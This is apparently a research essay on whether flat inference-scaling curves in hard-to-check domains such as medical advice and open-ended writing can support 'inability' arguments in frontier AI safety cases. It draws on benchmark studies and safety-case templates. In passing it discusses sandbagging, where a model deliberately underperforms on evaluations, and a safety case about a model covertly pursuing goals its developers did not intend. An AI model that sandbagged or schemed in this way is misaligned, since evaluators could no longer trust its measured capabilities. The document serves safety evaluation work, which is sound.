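# Small Returns to Inference Compute in Hard-to-Check Domains as Evidence in AI Safety Cases

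## What an inability argument claims and what it takes from a scaling curve

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a stated setting. Companies that build or run nuclear plants, aircraft and railways write safety cases before large decisions, such as whether to put a system into service, and a reviewer then looks for flaws in them. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the practice to industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which led people to doubt that following a list of design rules made a plant safe. Critics think safety cases often give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work, though most practitioners believe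 they do.

The idea has since spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) finds safety cases in the policies of leading developers and in international research agendas.

The simplest safety argument a developer can make is an inability argument, which claims that the system could not do the harmful thing even if someone removed every safeguard. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains this argument and three alternatives through the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument the robber is an infant, in a control argument he is in jail, in a trustworthiness argument he does not steal, and in a deference argument the head of the security firm vouches that the diamond is safe. Developers have relied mostly on inability arguments. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*,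 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument, whether or not they write it down.

Some abilities improve a great deal when a model uses more computation while working on a problem. Others seem to improve very little, many of them in domains where nobody can quickly check an answer. These small gains give some support to a safety argument, but they are only one of the things it needs. The argument is that if a hundred times more computation makes a model hardly any more persuasive, then a rich and malicious user cannot get a dangerous persuader just by paying for more computation. That conclusion would be a capability bound, a claim that performance will stay below a stated level under stated conditions.

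### From a risk to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) contains the most fully developed inability argument, a template for arguing that an AI system cannot help cyberattackers. It was written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at AISI, and uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. Claims near the top of the case, such as "the AI system cannot uplift cyberattackers", are too broad to prove directly. Claims at the bottom are narrow enough to test, such as a claim that the system scored no higher than a trainee on a particular set of exercises.

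The template connects its levels of claims with two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts that together cover it. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that an evaluator can measure, so that "the system is bad at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the system fails this test of finding vulnerabilities". Every substitution needs a side-claim that the two things are similar enough. Evidence supports the claims at the lowest level. The template also records defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence. For example, a hostile state may own a private collection of software vulnerabilities and could use it to train the model better than the evaluators did.

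The chain from risk to result starts with the objective that the system pose no unacceptable cyber risk. The next step is to define risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technically literate non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Developers need to test at least the easiest risk models, since a system that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. The tests use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises whose results should track the dangerous ability. Goemans and colleagues choose capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Their threshold is that the non-expert with the model must perform worse than a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker up. The chain ends with the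 evaluations, which may be automated runs, automated runs with a human overseer, or experiments in which people attempt the tasks with the model's help.

The template depends heavily on the flag, which makes success easy to check. The solver either finds the flag or does not, so a program can grade thousands of attempts overnight, and nobody disputes the grades. Persuasion and choosing a research direction have no equivalent, so anyone who applies the template to such abilities has to find a replacement for the flag first.

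A low score also counts as evidence only if the evaluators elicited the model's best performance. Elicitation covers prompts, tools, further training and scaffolds (programs around a model that give it tools, memory and a procedure to follow). According to Goemans and colleagues, it can fall short because the model holds back on purpose, which is called sandbagging, or because the evaluators don't try hard enough. How hard they must try depends on the attacker they have in mind. For the most sophisticated attackers, evaluators should repeat rounds of prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning (training on examples of the task) until no spurious failures remain and their efforts "begin to yield diminishing returns". Spurious failures are those with an easy fix, such as a garbled instruction or a refusal.

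A flat curve is relevant to a safety case because of that second condition. Evaluators can't try everything, so they need a good reason to stop, and the reason given is that recent effort has improved performance only a little. But Goemans and colleagues are writing about returns to elicitation effort as a whole, whereas a curve of performance against inference compute varies only the compute and holds the prompts, scaffold and training fixed. If the curve goes flat, more compute has stopped helping under that set-up, but a better scaffold could still raise the whole curve. The curve therefore settles only part of the claim about elicitation, and it is a mistake for a safety case to present it as settling all of it.

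### How to read an inference-scaling curve

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes two ways to use it. Serial use puts all the compute into one long attempt, which lets the model explore, notice mistakes and fix them. Parallel use divides the same amount among many shorter attempts, in the hope that at least one succeeds.

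Making many attempts in parallel improves the final answer only if there is a way to pick out a right one. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds one time in ten, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts is right is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. Someone who can recognise a right answer will therefore succeed about 88 percent of the time, while someone who picks one of the twenty at random will still succeed only 10 percent of the time. Any test, model or person that scores candidate answers so that the best can be kept is called a verifier. Serial work needs something similar along the way, because a model that gets no sign of an error is unlikely to go back and correct it.

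An inference-scaling curve plots performance against the inference compute allowed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) builds its curves from the best score the model reached in each attempt and the token count at which it first reached that score. The attempt counts as zero before that point and as its best score from then on, and the curve is the average over all attempts. The curve can therefore never fall, and a model keeps credit for a right answer that it later abandoned for a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most of their benchmarks. The published height of such a curve can therefore depend on a verifier that a real user might not have.

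They define a plateau by the growth that remains at the right-hand edge. Write *y* for performance and "cap" for the largest budget tested:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when it is below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, growth counts as weak if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 of a point. This standard is strict, but it covers only the range between half the cap and the cap, so any claim about ten times the cap is an extrapolation.

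Most of these charts use a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each step to the right multiplies the budget. OpenAI's 2024 charts for o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, use one, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces them. On such an axis, the phrase "diminishing returns" can mislead. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. If each doubling adds 3 points, going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds 3 points for 1 million extra tokens, and going from 32 million to 64 million adds the same 3 points for 32 million extra. The return per token has fallen by a factor of 32, but the chart still shows a straight rising line, and an attacker who can afford more tokens can keep increasing the success rate. A developer could truthfully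 write "returns diminish" about this curve, but that would not support a bound.

If a curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower limit on what the model can do, and AISI's results show that it can be far too low. AISI estimates how long a task the best models can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a skilled human would need. On its narrow cyber tasks, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A separate AISI exercise simulates a network intrusion that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator with a budget of 3 million would have wrongly concluded that the models could not do it.

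A curve that has stopped rising is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached its limit or the test may have imposed one. McFadyen and colleagues name turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of long contexts as causes of false plateaus, and they warn that even their own weak results are specific to their protocol and that gains could be larger under another. Budgets that earlier evaluators treated as normal turned out to be on a part of the curve that was still rising steeply. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 points on average, though gains varied widely between models and the average comes from only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software repairs, nearly doubling an already generous budget added 0.3 points.

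Real plateaus seem to be common. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds one past some number of tokens in every release period it covers. It also finds that models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget, so a plateau is specific to a model or generation of models, and the next may level off elsewhere. AISI adds that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so the shape of the curve changes as well as its height. For this sort of reason, Brown argues in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that developers' risk frameworks should account for realistic high-compute use.

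### What makes a domain fuzzy

AISI suspects that gains from inference compute are largest where a model can check its own work and recover from errors, as in code, cyber and mathematics, and smaller where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. If so, flat curves are more likely in the second kind of domain. AISI lists this among its open questions, so it remains a conjecture, though it has some evidence behind it and is consistent with the arithmetic of the twenty attempts.

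A fuzzy domain is one where success cannot be checked quickly, cheaply and by an agreed rule. Domains fail that test for different reasons, and four of them need separate treatment:

- The answer comes late. A forecaster who gives an election a 70 percent chance of going one way has to wait for the election.
- The answer is costly to measure. To learn whether a message persuades, someone must recruit people, ask them what they think, show them the message and ask again.
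- The answer needs experiments. Whether a research idea was worth pursuing becomes clear only after somebody has pursued it, and often a rival idea as well.
- The situation cannot be replayed. A company enters a market once, and nobody gets to see what the other strategy would have done.

Each of these four difficulties has a different remedy. Using past questions with known outcomes avoids the wait for new ones, if the model has not been exposed to those outcomes. More money would pay for more survey participants, and a model that predicts how people respond might replace some of them. Agents that run experiments autonomously would shorten the time needed to test a research idea. Replaying a strategy requires a good simulator. A bound that relies on the lack of a verifier lasts as long as the particular difficulty behind it, and there is no reason to expect all four to last equally long.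 Medical advice and open-ended writing are milder cases because a competent reader can grade an answer within minutes, but it is hard to get readers to agree on the grade.

Some of the harms that developers worry about most involve abilities that are hard to check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. Automated research is another concern. In a February 2026 risk report, the AI developer Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and development, which is an inability argument about an ability that is partly hard to check. The model had outgrown most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The evaluation group METR assessed the argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.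 The survey's most important question was whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50 percent, which could mean 1 percent or 49 percent. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on outside evidence and judged the evidence in the report inadequate. A measured curve that had visibly flattened would look like a large improvement over such a survey.

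### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument from small returns to a capability bound has five premises.

1. Measured returns to inference compute are small over the tested range.
2. The test tasks represent the harmful ability.
3. The methods tested are as good as those that others will use.
4. No verifier, simulator, tool or training available during the period covered will change the curve.
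5. The plateau lies below the danger level by a margin.

If all five hold, the system will stay below the danger level in the stated setting for the stated period. The five resemble the standard structure that Clymer and colleagues give for any inability argument, but here the scaling curve provides part of the evidence that elicitation was thorough.

A reader can get only premise 1 from the curve, and first has to check that the curve is not a straight line on a logarithmic axis and that a timeout did not cause the plateau.

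In Premise 2, the template substitutes tasks for the harm by claiming that the tasks represent it. Goemans and colleagues record a non-technical defeater for this premise, which is that evaluators under commercial pressure have a reason to pick tasks the system does badly on. Fuzzy domains add another problem, because evaluators need tasks that someone can grade, and making a task gradable usually means removing whatever made the real activity hard to judge. For example, a quiz about research methods is easy to grade but may measure very little of a system's research judgment.

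Premise 3, that the tested methods match what others will use, is hard to support because there are far fewer evaluators than users. Clymer and colleagues say that a test team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task. They ask the team to show either that it is "sufficiently competitive" with bad actors or that progress in scaffolds will be too small to matter. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks an inability case published by Google DeepMind, lists added scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context as an open defeater and rates it high. It concludes that many of the defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument standing alone. They are less serious for the reworked case because it also relies on safeguards.

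Premise 4 concerns time. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the same DeepMind document, which argues that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot do severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They wanted a justified period of validity and an account of what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. They also noted that the developer is working to build many of the abilities whose absence the case relies on, because those abilities make a better product. The same is true of nearly every fuzzy domain. Customers will pay for good forecasts and sound strategic advice, so somebody is always trying to make the scaling curve steeper. To allow for such gains, Buhl and colleagues suggest including one buffer for a year of expected improvements from scaffolds and prompts and another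 for further training, then writing a new safety case once the system has used them up.

Premise 5 is the one premise that a flat curve alone never establishes, because a model can level off at 5 percent or at 95 percent. McFadyen and colleagues score the simulated network intrusion by 32 milestones, and two Anthropic models plateaued on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, seems to have levelled off at a low score, while Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so after completing most of the milestones. Both curves count as flat by the test of remaining growth, but nobody would offer the second as evidence of inability.

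To establish premise 5, a developer has to mark the danger level on the same scale as the curve. In the cyber template the trainee's score does this, though Goemans and colleagues admit that even there the human baselines are hard to get right. In fuzzy domains the mark is often missing, because it is not obvious how many percentage points of opinion change make a persuasive model dangerous, or how good at strategy a model has to be. The margin between the curve and the danger level has to cover all the other errors, including a proxy task that was slightly too hard and a scaffold that the evaluators did not think of. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the dangerous task, since a system that fails those too is far from the danger level. This does not answer the broader objection that tests cannot set upper bounds on capability at all.

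AISI considers the template's inability argument good for systems with low enough capabilities. It becomes less confident as test results approach a threshold, because doubts about whether the tests capture the real ability, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging then matter more. Clymer and colleagues likewise rate tests for dangerous capabilities strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on how far they extend to more powerful systems. In cyber, the template's own domain, models have since moved much closer to the capability levels at which the argument is weak. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A developer who still wants to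 argue from inability for a model like that will have to look to other abilities, and flat curves seem most likely in the fuzzy domains.

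## Medical advice: a benchmark flat in tokens but not in attempts

Medical advice is a useful example because it is a fuzzy domain with a measured scaling curve, although giving good medical advice is not a dangerous ability and no developer needs to argue that a model lacks it. The curve is about as flat as a developer could hope for. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI produced it in June 2026 by putting a medical benchmark through the same procedure as four others from software engineering, mathematics and academic knowledge.

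McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on all five benchmarks, three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6). The budget for each attempt was 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions), 10 million on FrontierMath, TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and HealthBench (the medical benchmark), and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. They also reused AISI's earlier results on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, and on the simulated network intrusion, with budgets of up to 100 million.

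A model could submit any number of answers within an attempt. After each submission, the scaffold prompted it to refine its answer or try something substantially different. In one condition, the model got the same neutral acknowledgement whatever it submitted. In the other, called oracle feedback, it was told whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many of the possible points it had earned. An attempt ended when the tokens ran out, when the model got everything right under oracle feedback, or when a judge model judged that at least three submissions in a row meant the same thing.

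### Ten million tokens that the models did not use

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations in which a member of the public or a health professional asks a model for help. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for it, with a median of 11 per conversation. One criterion might award points for telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, and another might deduct points for a wrong dose. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

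McFadyen and colleagues took 100 conversations from HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 that are difficult even for frontier models, according to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). Physicians set the criteria for a good reply, but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the replies against them.

Raising the token budget from 16,000, a usual allowance for this benchmark, to 10 million added 0.3 ± 0.4 points out of 100. This was the only benchmark in the study on which all six models' scores levelled off before 16,000 tokens.

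However, the models used little of the larger budget. Every attempt without feedback, and 99.5 percent of those with it, ended because the model kept submitting much the same reply. So the flat line out to 10 million tokens mostly covers tokens the models were allowed to use but didn't. Perhaps the models had nothing to add, in which case the plateau is real. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a scaffold made a model keep working, for instance by having it check each claim in its reply against a medical reference.

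### What the gain from repeated attempts counts

Repeated submission helped much more, raising the success rate on HealthBench by 14 percentage points between the first submission and the best one. Ninety percent of that gain came by the third submission. Independent attempts helped even more. When the same total budget was split among ten of them, the chance that at least one succeeded was 78 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single long attempt. HealthBench gained more from independent attempts than any of the other four benchmarks did.

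The 14 and the 0.3 are on different scales, so they do not show that attempts help almost fifty times as much as tokens. The 0.3 is a change in the rubric score. For the analysis of attempts, McFadyen and colleagues converted that score to pass or fail, with the pass mark at the median of 0.38, so the 14 means that 14 more attempts in every hundred passed. A reply that improves from 0.36 to 0.39 gains 3 points out of 100 on the rubric but goes from a fail to a pass. If many replies score near the pass mark, a modest improvement in quality will raise the pass rate a lot. The two results are also compatible, because the extra submissions were short and nearly all of their benefit came within the first 16,000 tokens.

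Both figures are also based on the best submission. This matters a great deal on HealthBench because models often reached a good reply and then moved away from it. When only the first or last submission counted, results fell more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro results did not fall, because a model that had found a working repair kept it. A patient who reads only the final reply would therefore miss much of the 14-point gain.

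Someone could still recover the gain from repeated attempts by choosing better among the replies. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a language model pick from the submissions, and on some benchmarks this closed much of the gap. The result may not carry over to medical advice, because choosing is harder where no reply is plainly right, but a developer can't dismiss the gain as an artefact of scoring. Choosing can't help when every reply fails, which happened in about one conversation in five. At least one of ten attempts passed 78 percent of the time, compared with the 99.9 percent expected if each had an independent 50 percent chance, so attempts at the same conversation tend to fail together.

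Telling the models their score while they worked made little difference on HealthBench. Repeated submission added 16 points with oracle feedback and 13 without, and feedback had no significant effect on eventual success in a regression. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gains were 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Feedback probably helped less on HealthBench because a model can't work out from a total score, such as 14 points out of 30, which criteria it missed. A verifier that is useful for picking the best reply may therefore do little to help a model write a better one.

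Some of the gain from attempts may also be luck in the grading. McFadyen and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against two stronger judge models, on replies where those two roughly agreed. Its errors averaged close to zero, but their standard deviation was 0.24, which is large relative to a pass mark of 0.38. The study argues that errors in both directions cancel out. That holds for an average, but keeping the best of several scores favours replies the judge overrated. If three differently worded replies were each truly worth 0.30, and the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, each reply would have a 37 percent chance of passing and there would be a 75 percent chance that at least one passed, with no improvement in quality. The judge's errors cluster by conversation, so the real inflation is smaller, but I would not assume it is negligible.

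In *Cura 1T*, a separate team (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found much less to gain from extra attempts. They sampled several replies per conversation from the model Kimi-K2.6, and the best rubric score was close to the average. Most of the lost points came from things the replies left out, and further samples presumably left out the same things. The team used a different model and had no pass mark to magnify small differences, either of which could explain the contrast. It is therefore still uncertain how much better the best of many replies on HealthBench is than a typical one.

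### Flat curves where answers are easy to check

The safety argument would be simpler if flat curves appeared only in fuzzy domains. The other benchmarks don't divide up that way.

| Benchmark | What decides success | Budget increase (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | A model applying physicians' criteria | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
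| Humanity's Last Exam | A model comparing with a known answer | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | A program | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software tests | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| TerminalBench | Software tests | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |

The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the budget ratio, which gives points per tenfold increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues use the same units for the slope at the budget cap, which they calculate over only the final doubling. For example, a curve that rises from 50.0 points at 5 million tokens to 50.2 at 10 million has a slope of 0.2 / 0.301, or about 0.7. That is below their threshold of 1, so they count the remaining growth as weak. If the curve had reached 50.4, the slope would have been about 1.3 and they would count the curve as still growing.

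Scores rose by the same 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, even though the first is graded by software tests and the second by a rubric. But the gain on SWE-Bench Pro took less than a doubling of the budget, while the gain on HealthBench took a 600-fold increase. TerminalBench scores rose only slightly, but the budget increase was also small, so the curve is steep.

Humanity's Last Exam is harder to reconcile with the view that a task's fuzziness explains flat scores. Its questions have definite answers but, as on HealthBench, the models had no tools to check their work. The larger budget still added 8 points. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that room for search, revision and tool use matters as well as self-checking. Fuzzy tasks may offer less opportunity for all four, but the study can't establish that with only one fuzzy benchmark.

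### Newer models and higher plateaus

Newer models usually gain more from extra tokens, so a small fixed budget also understates the speed of progress. AISI finds that the trend in the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

HealthBench is an exception. McFadyen and colleagues computed the rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between a model's release date and how fast its score rises with extra tokens. It was 0.94 for the capture-the-flag challenges, 0.60 for FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and −0.07 for HealthBench. Release date barely predicted the best HealthBench score either. The correlations are rough because they come from only six models, but the HealthBench curve stayed flat across three successive models from each of two developers. This is the study's most encouraging result for someone who wants to base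 a bound on it.

Later models have nonetheless improved at medical advice. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for quick replies, does about as well on the company's hardest health evaluations as its Thinking models, which reason at length. This is consistent with small returns to inference compute. The same post reports a substantial improvement over GPT-5.3 Instant, released two months earlier, so performance rose even though long reasoning added little. OpenAI also had physicians write replies with unlimited time and internet access, and a separate panel of physicians rated the model's replies higher. If the danger level for some ability were the performance of a competent professional, a plateau like this one would already be above it.

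Mythos Preview's high plateau on the simulated network intrusion raises the same problem for a dangerous ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a sense of that level in practice, reporting that a newer checkpoint of the model completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The plateau itself is also open to doubt, because AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps and was still improving at 100 million tokens. Whether a curve counts as flat can evidently depend on the checkpoint and on a few runs.

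### A property of the protocol

McFadyen and colleagues describe their findings as a conservative lower bound on what inference scaling can achieve, because their weak results are specific to one protocol built around a single simple scaffold, but a safety case needs an upper bound.

They offer three possible explanations for the HealthBench plateau, each with different consequences for a bound. The models may lack medical knowledge that a search tool could supply. The judge may be unable to detect further improvement, in which case the models could keep getting better while the score stayed the same. Or the scaffold may be poorly suited to the task, and another team could build a better one.

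Some evidence suggests that a different set-up raises the score. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes DR. INFO, a medical assistant that retrieves documents before it replies. DR. INFO scored 0.68 on HealthBench Hard, against 0.46 for GPT-5. Its makers ran the test themselves, and part of the lead may come from style, since the *KMed-31B Technical Report* notes that longer replies tend to meet more criteria. Even so, a gap of 0.22 makes it unlikely that the plateau marks the limit of what current models can do.

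Further training also raised the score. After finding that extra samples barely helped, Chen and colleagues trained Kimi-K2.6 on synthetic examples aimed at the points its replies had omitted, along with material for other medical tasks. Its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 0.222 to 0.368, a gain that a bound based on the flat token curve would have missed entirely. They excluded the benchmark's conversations from the training data but used its scores to decide which rounds of training to keep, so some of the gain may be specific to the benchmark.

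## Open-ended writing: good answers are produced but not picked out

On HealthBench, a user could benefit from repeated attempts only by recognising the good reply. This problem is worse in open-ended writing. A model can write 64 versions of a story or a product review in minutes, but no simple test shows which is best.

The usual procedure is best-of-n sampling, in which the user generates n answers independently and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. The verifier is often a reward model, trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

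### How much a weak verifier costs

Suppose that the quality of the candidates for one prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and that the verifier's scores correlate with quality across those candidates with correlation *r*. If scores and quality are jointly normal, a candidate whose score lies *z* standard deviations above the average score has an expected quality *r* × *s* × *z* above the average. The highest of n scores lies, on average, *m*ₙ standard deviations up, where *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. So the chosen answer beats the average answer by

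$$\text{gain}(n) = r \, s \, m_n$$

For 16 candidates, *m*ₙ is about 1.77, so a verifier with *r* = 0.1 gains 0.18*s* and one with *r* = 0.6 gains 1.06*s*.

| Candidates | *m*ₙ | Gain at *r* = 0.1 | Gain at *r* = 0.6 | Gain at *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06*s* | 0.34*s* | 0.56*s* |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.18*s* | 1.06*s* | 1.77*s* |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.23*s* | 1.41*s* | 2.34*s* |
| 256 | 2.83 | 0.28*s* | 1.70*s* | 2.83*s* |

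With the weak verifier, going from 16 candidates to 256 takes 16 times as much compute and adds only 0.1*s*, which most evaluations would record as a plateau. Two candidates with the better verifier give a better result than 256 with the weak one. Reaching 1.06*s* with the weak verifier through sampling alone would take more than 10²⁵ candidates. A better verifier raises the whole curve without any change to the model that writes the answers.

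The last column is the headroom, the difference between a typical answer and the best answer in the pool. The gain divided by the headroom equals *r* for any number of candidates. Several studies publish the share of headroom that a verifier captured, which under these assumptions is an estimate of *r*.

The formula can overestimate how well verifiers perform because it assumes that *r* is as high among the top-scoring candidates as among the rest. Verifiers have biases, such as one toward long answers, and the top scorer in a large pool is often the candidate that benefits most from the bias. When that happens, the real curve rises less than the formula predicts, or even falls.

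### Sixty-four drafts and the wrong judge

The clearest measurement comes from *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026). Ma and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write in the style of particular users across nine datasets. Three datasets consisted of short texts such as headlines and tweets, three of long answers to personal questions, and three of explanations of why a product or place would suit someone. Each prompt included a few samples of the user's past activity or a summary of it. The model wrote up to 64 candidates per prompt, and Ma and colleagues scored each one by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words it shares, in the same order, with the text the user actually wrote.

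Selecting the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L kept raising the score up to 64 candidates on every dataset. Ma and colleagues then used four general reward models of seven or eight billion parameters to select instead, giving them the same user profile. With 64 candidates, the best of the four captured between −5 and 23 percent of the headroom, and under 12 percent on eight of the nine datasets. A negative share means that the chosen draft was worse than a single random one. On the long answers, none of the four did better with more candidates than with one. On paper titles, ROUGE-L fell by 0.038 between one candidate and 64 when one of the reward models made the selection.

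Selectors trained for the task did much better on the same drafts. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned one of the reward models on other candidate pools from the same generator, labelled by their overlap with what users wrote, and it captured 22 to 70 percent of the headroom. A ranking model with 30 million parameters, which takes the generator's internal states as input instead of the text, captured 12 to 66 percent. Under the formula's assumptions, training the selectors raised *r* from roughly 0.1 to around 0.4 without any change to the generator.

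Part of this headroom may come from using ROUGE-L to measure quality. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, agreed with ROUGE-L about the best draft in only 12 to 37 percent of pools, and the correlation between the two within a pool was 0.38 to 0.64. By the formula, a selector that was perfect by ROUGE-L would therefore capture only about 40 to 60 percent of the headroom by BLEU. Human readers might agree with either measure less than the two agree with each other, since both are based on word overlap. Ma and colleagues did no human study, and the absolute gains are modest. On news headlines, their default ranker raised ROUGE-L from 0.144 with one draft to about 0.159 with 64.

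The trained selectors also probably learned little about individual users. In a further test on the recommendation datasets, swapping in another user's data changed the ROUGE-L of the selected drafts by at most 0.0008. The selectors had apparently learned what human-written texts of each kind look like, more than what a particular person likes. This makes little difference for a capability bound, since *r* rose either way.

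A second line of evidence shows a similar pattern but relies on a weaker measure. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe how the information company Thomson Reuters turned open models into one for legal, tax and news work. To check that an early stage of training had not narrowed the model's range, they sampled many replies to each held-out prompt and computed the expected best reward among *k* of them. This reward kept rising with *k* on all four groups of tasks: summaries, varied professional queries, citations in research reports and questions about the model's identity.

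Here, though, the rewards that define the best reply come largely from model judges, so some of the rise can be luck in the grading, as on HealthBench. If the judge scores each reply once, and its scores for the same reply vary as much as average scores vary between replies, half the rise is luck. The other half comes from replies that the judge rates higher on average, but these are better work only if experts agree with the judge. Chen, Parker and colleagues treat that agreement as a separate property that they have to establish by asking experts. A steadily rising best reward is therefore weak evidence of headroom that a reader would notice.

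Writing scores in the same report seem to separate models poorly. Ten large models score between 77.9 and 80.7 on writing, compared with 39.9 to 66.8 on coding. The ten may write about equally well, or they may differ in ways the graders can't detect. In the second case, a curve of writing score against compute would look flat for any of them.

### Drafts that are all alike

Selection also fails when *s* is small, because even a perfect verifier can't improve results by choosing among identical candidates. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, argue that this happens with small models. They took three models from different families, each with two to three billion parameters, drew 64 answers to each of 250 prompts, grouped the answers by meaning, and returned the most central answer from the largest group. This method added 10 to 29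 percentage points on mathematics, but at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale for open-ended prompts.

For a typical open-ended prompt, almost all 64 answers fell into one group. A seven-billion-parameter model from one of the families was just as repetitive, but the base version of the main model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gave varied answers. Ahmed and Elafifi conclude that instruction training, not model size, causes the sameness. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, added variety but lowered average quality by more than the variety was worth, for a net loss of 0.64 points.

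This is a serious alternative to the weak-verifier explanation, but the experiment tests it only partly. Voting returns the most typical answer, which on an open-ended prompt is likely to be of about average quality, so the gain from voting could be small even if a good judge could find much better answers among the samples. Grouping answers by meaning also hides differences in execution, such as how well two essays make the same argument.

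Fiction gives some evidence that sampled answers do differ in quality. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a model with four or eight billion parameters wrote n stories for each prompt, compared every pair, and kept the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, the reference judge, then compared the selected story with other stories for the same prompt. The selected story won more than half the time from n = 2 onward, its win rate rose with every increase in n, and the larger model gained more than the smaller at each n. So even a small model can pick out its better stories to some extent, at least as judged by a stronger model. Pairwise comparison may explain why this worked where Ma and colleagues' reward models failed, since those score each text alone. But the two studies also differ in task and measure of success, and "a better story" is closer to what general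 judges learn than "what this user would have written".

### Judging more carefully

If selection is the bottleneck, an obvious response is to use more computation for judging. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with an ordinary language model and no extra training. A standard judge model outputs a single score, such as 4 out of 5, and two long solutions often get the same one. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the scores on a 20-step scale, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. They repeat the scoring several times and split the question "is this correct?" into three narrower ones.

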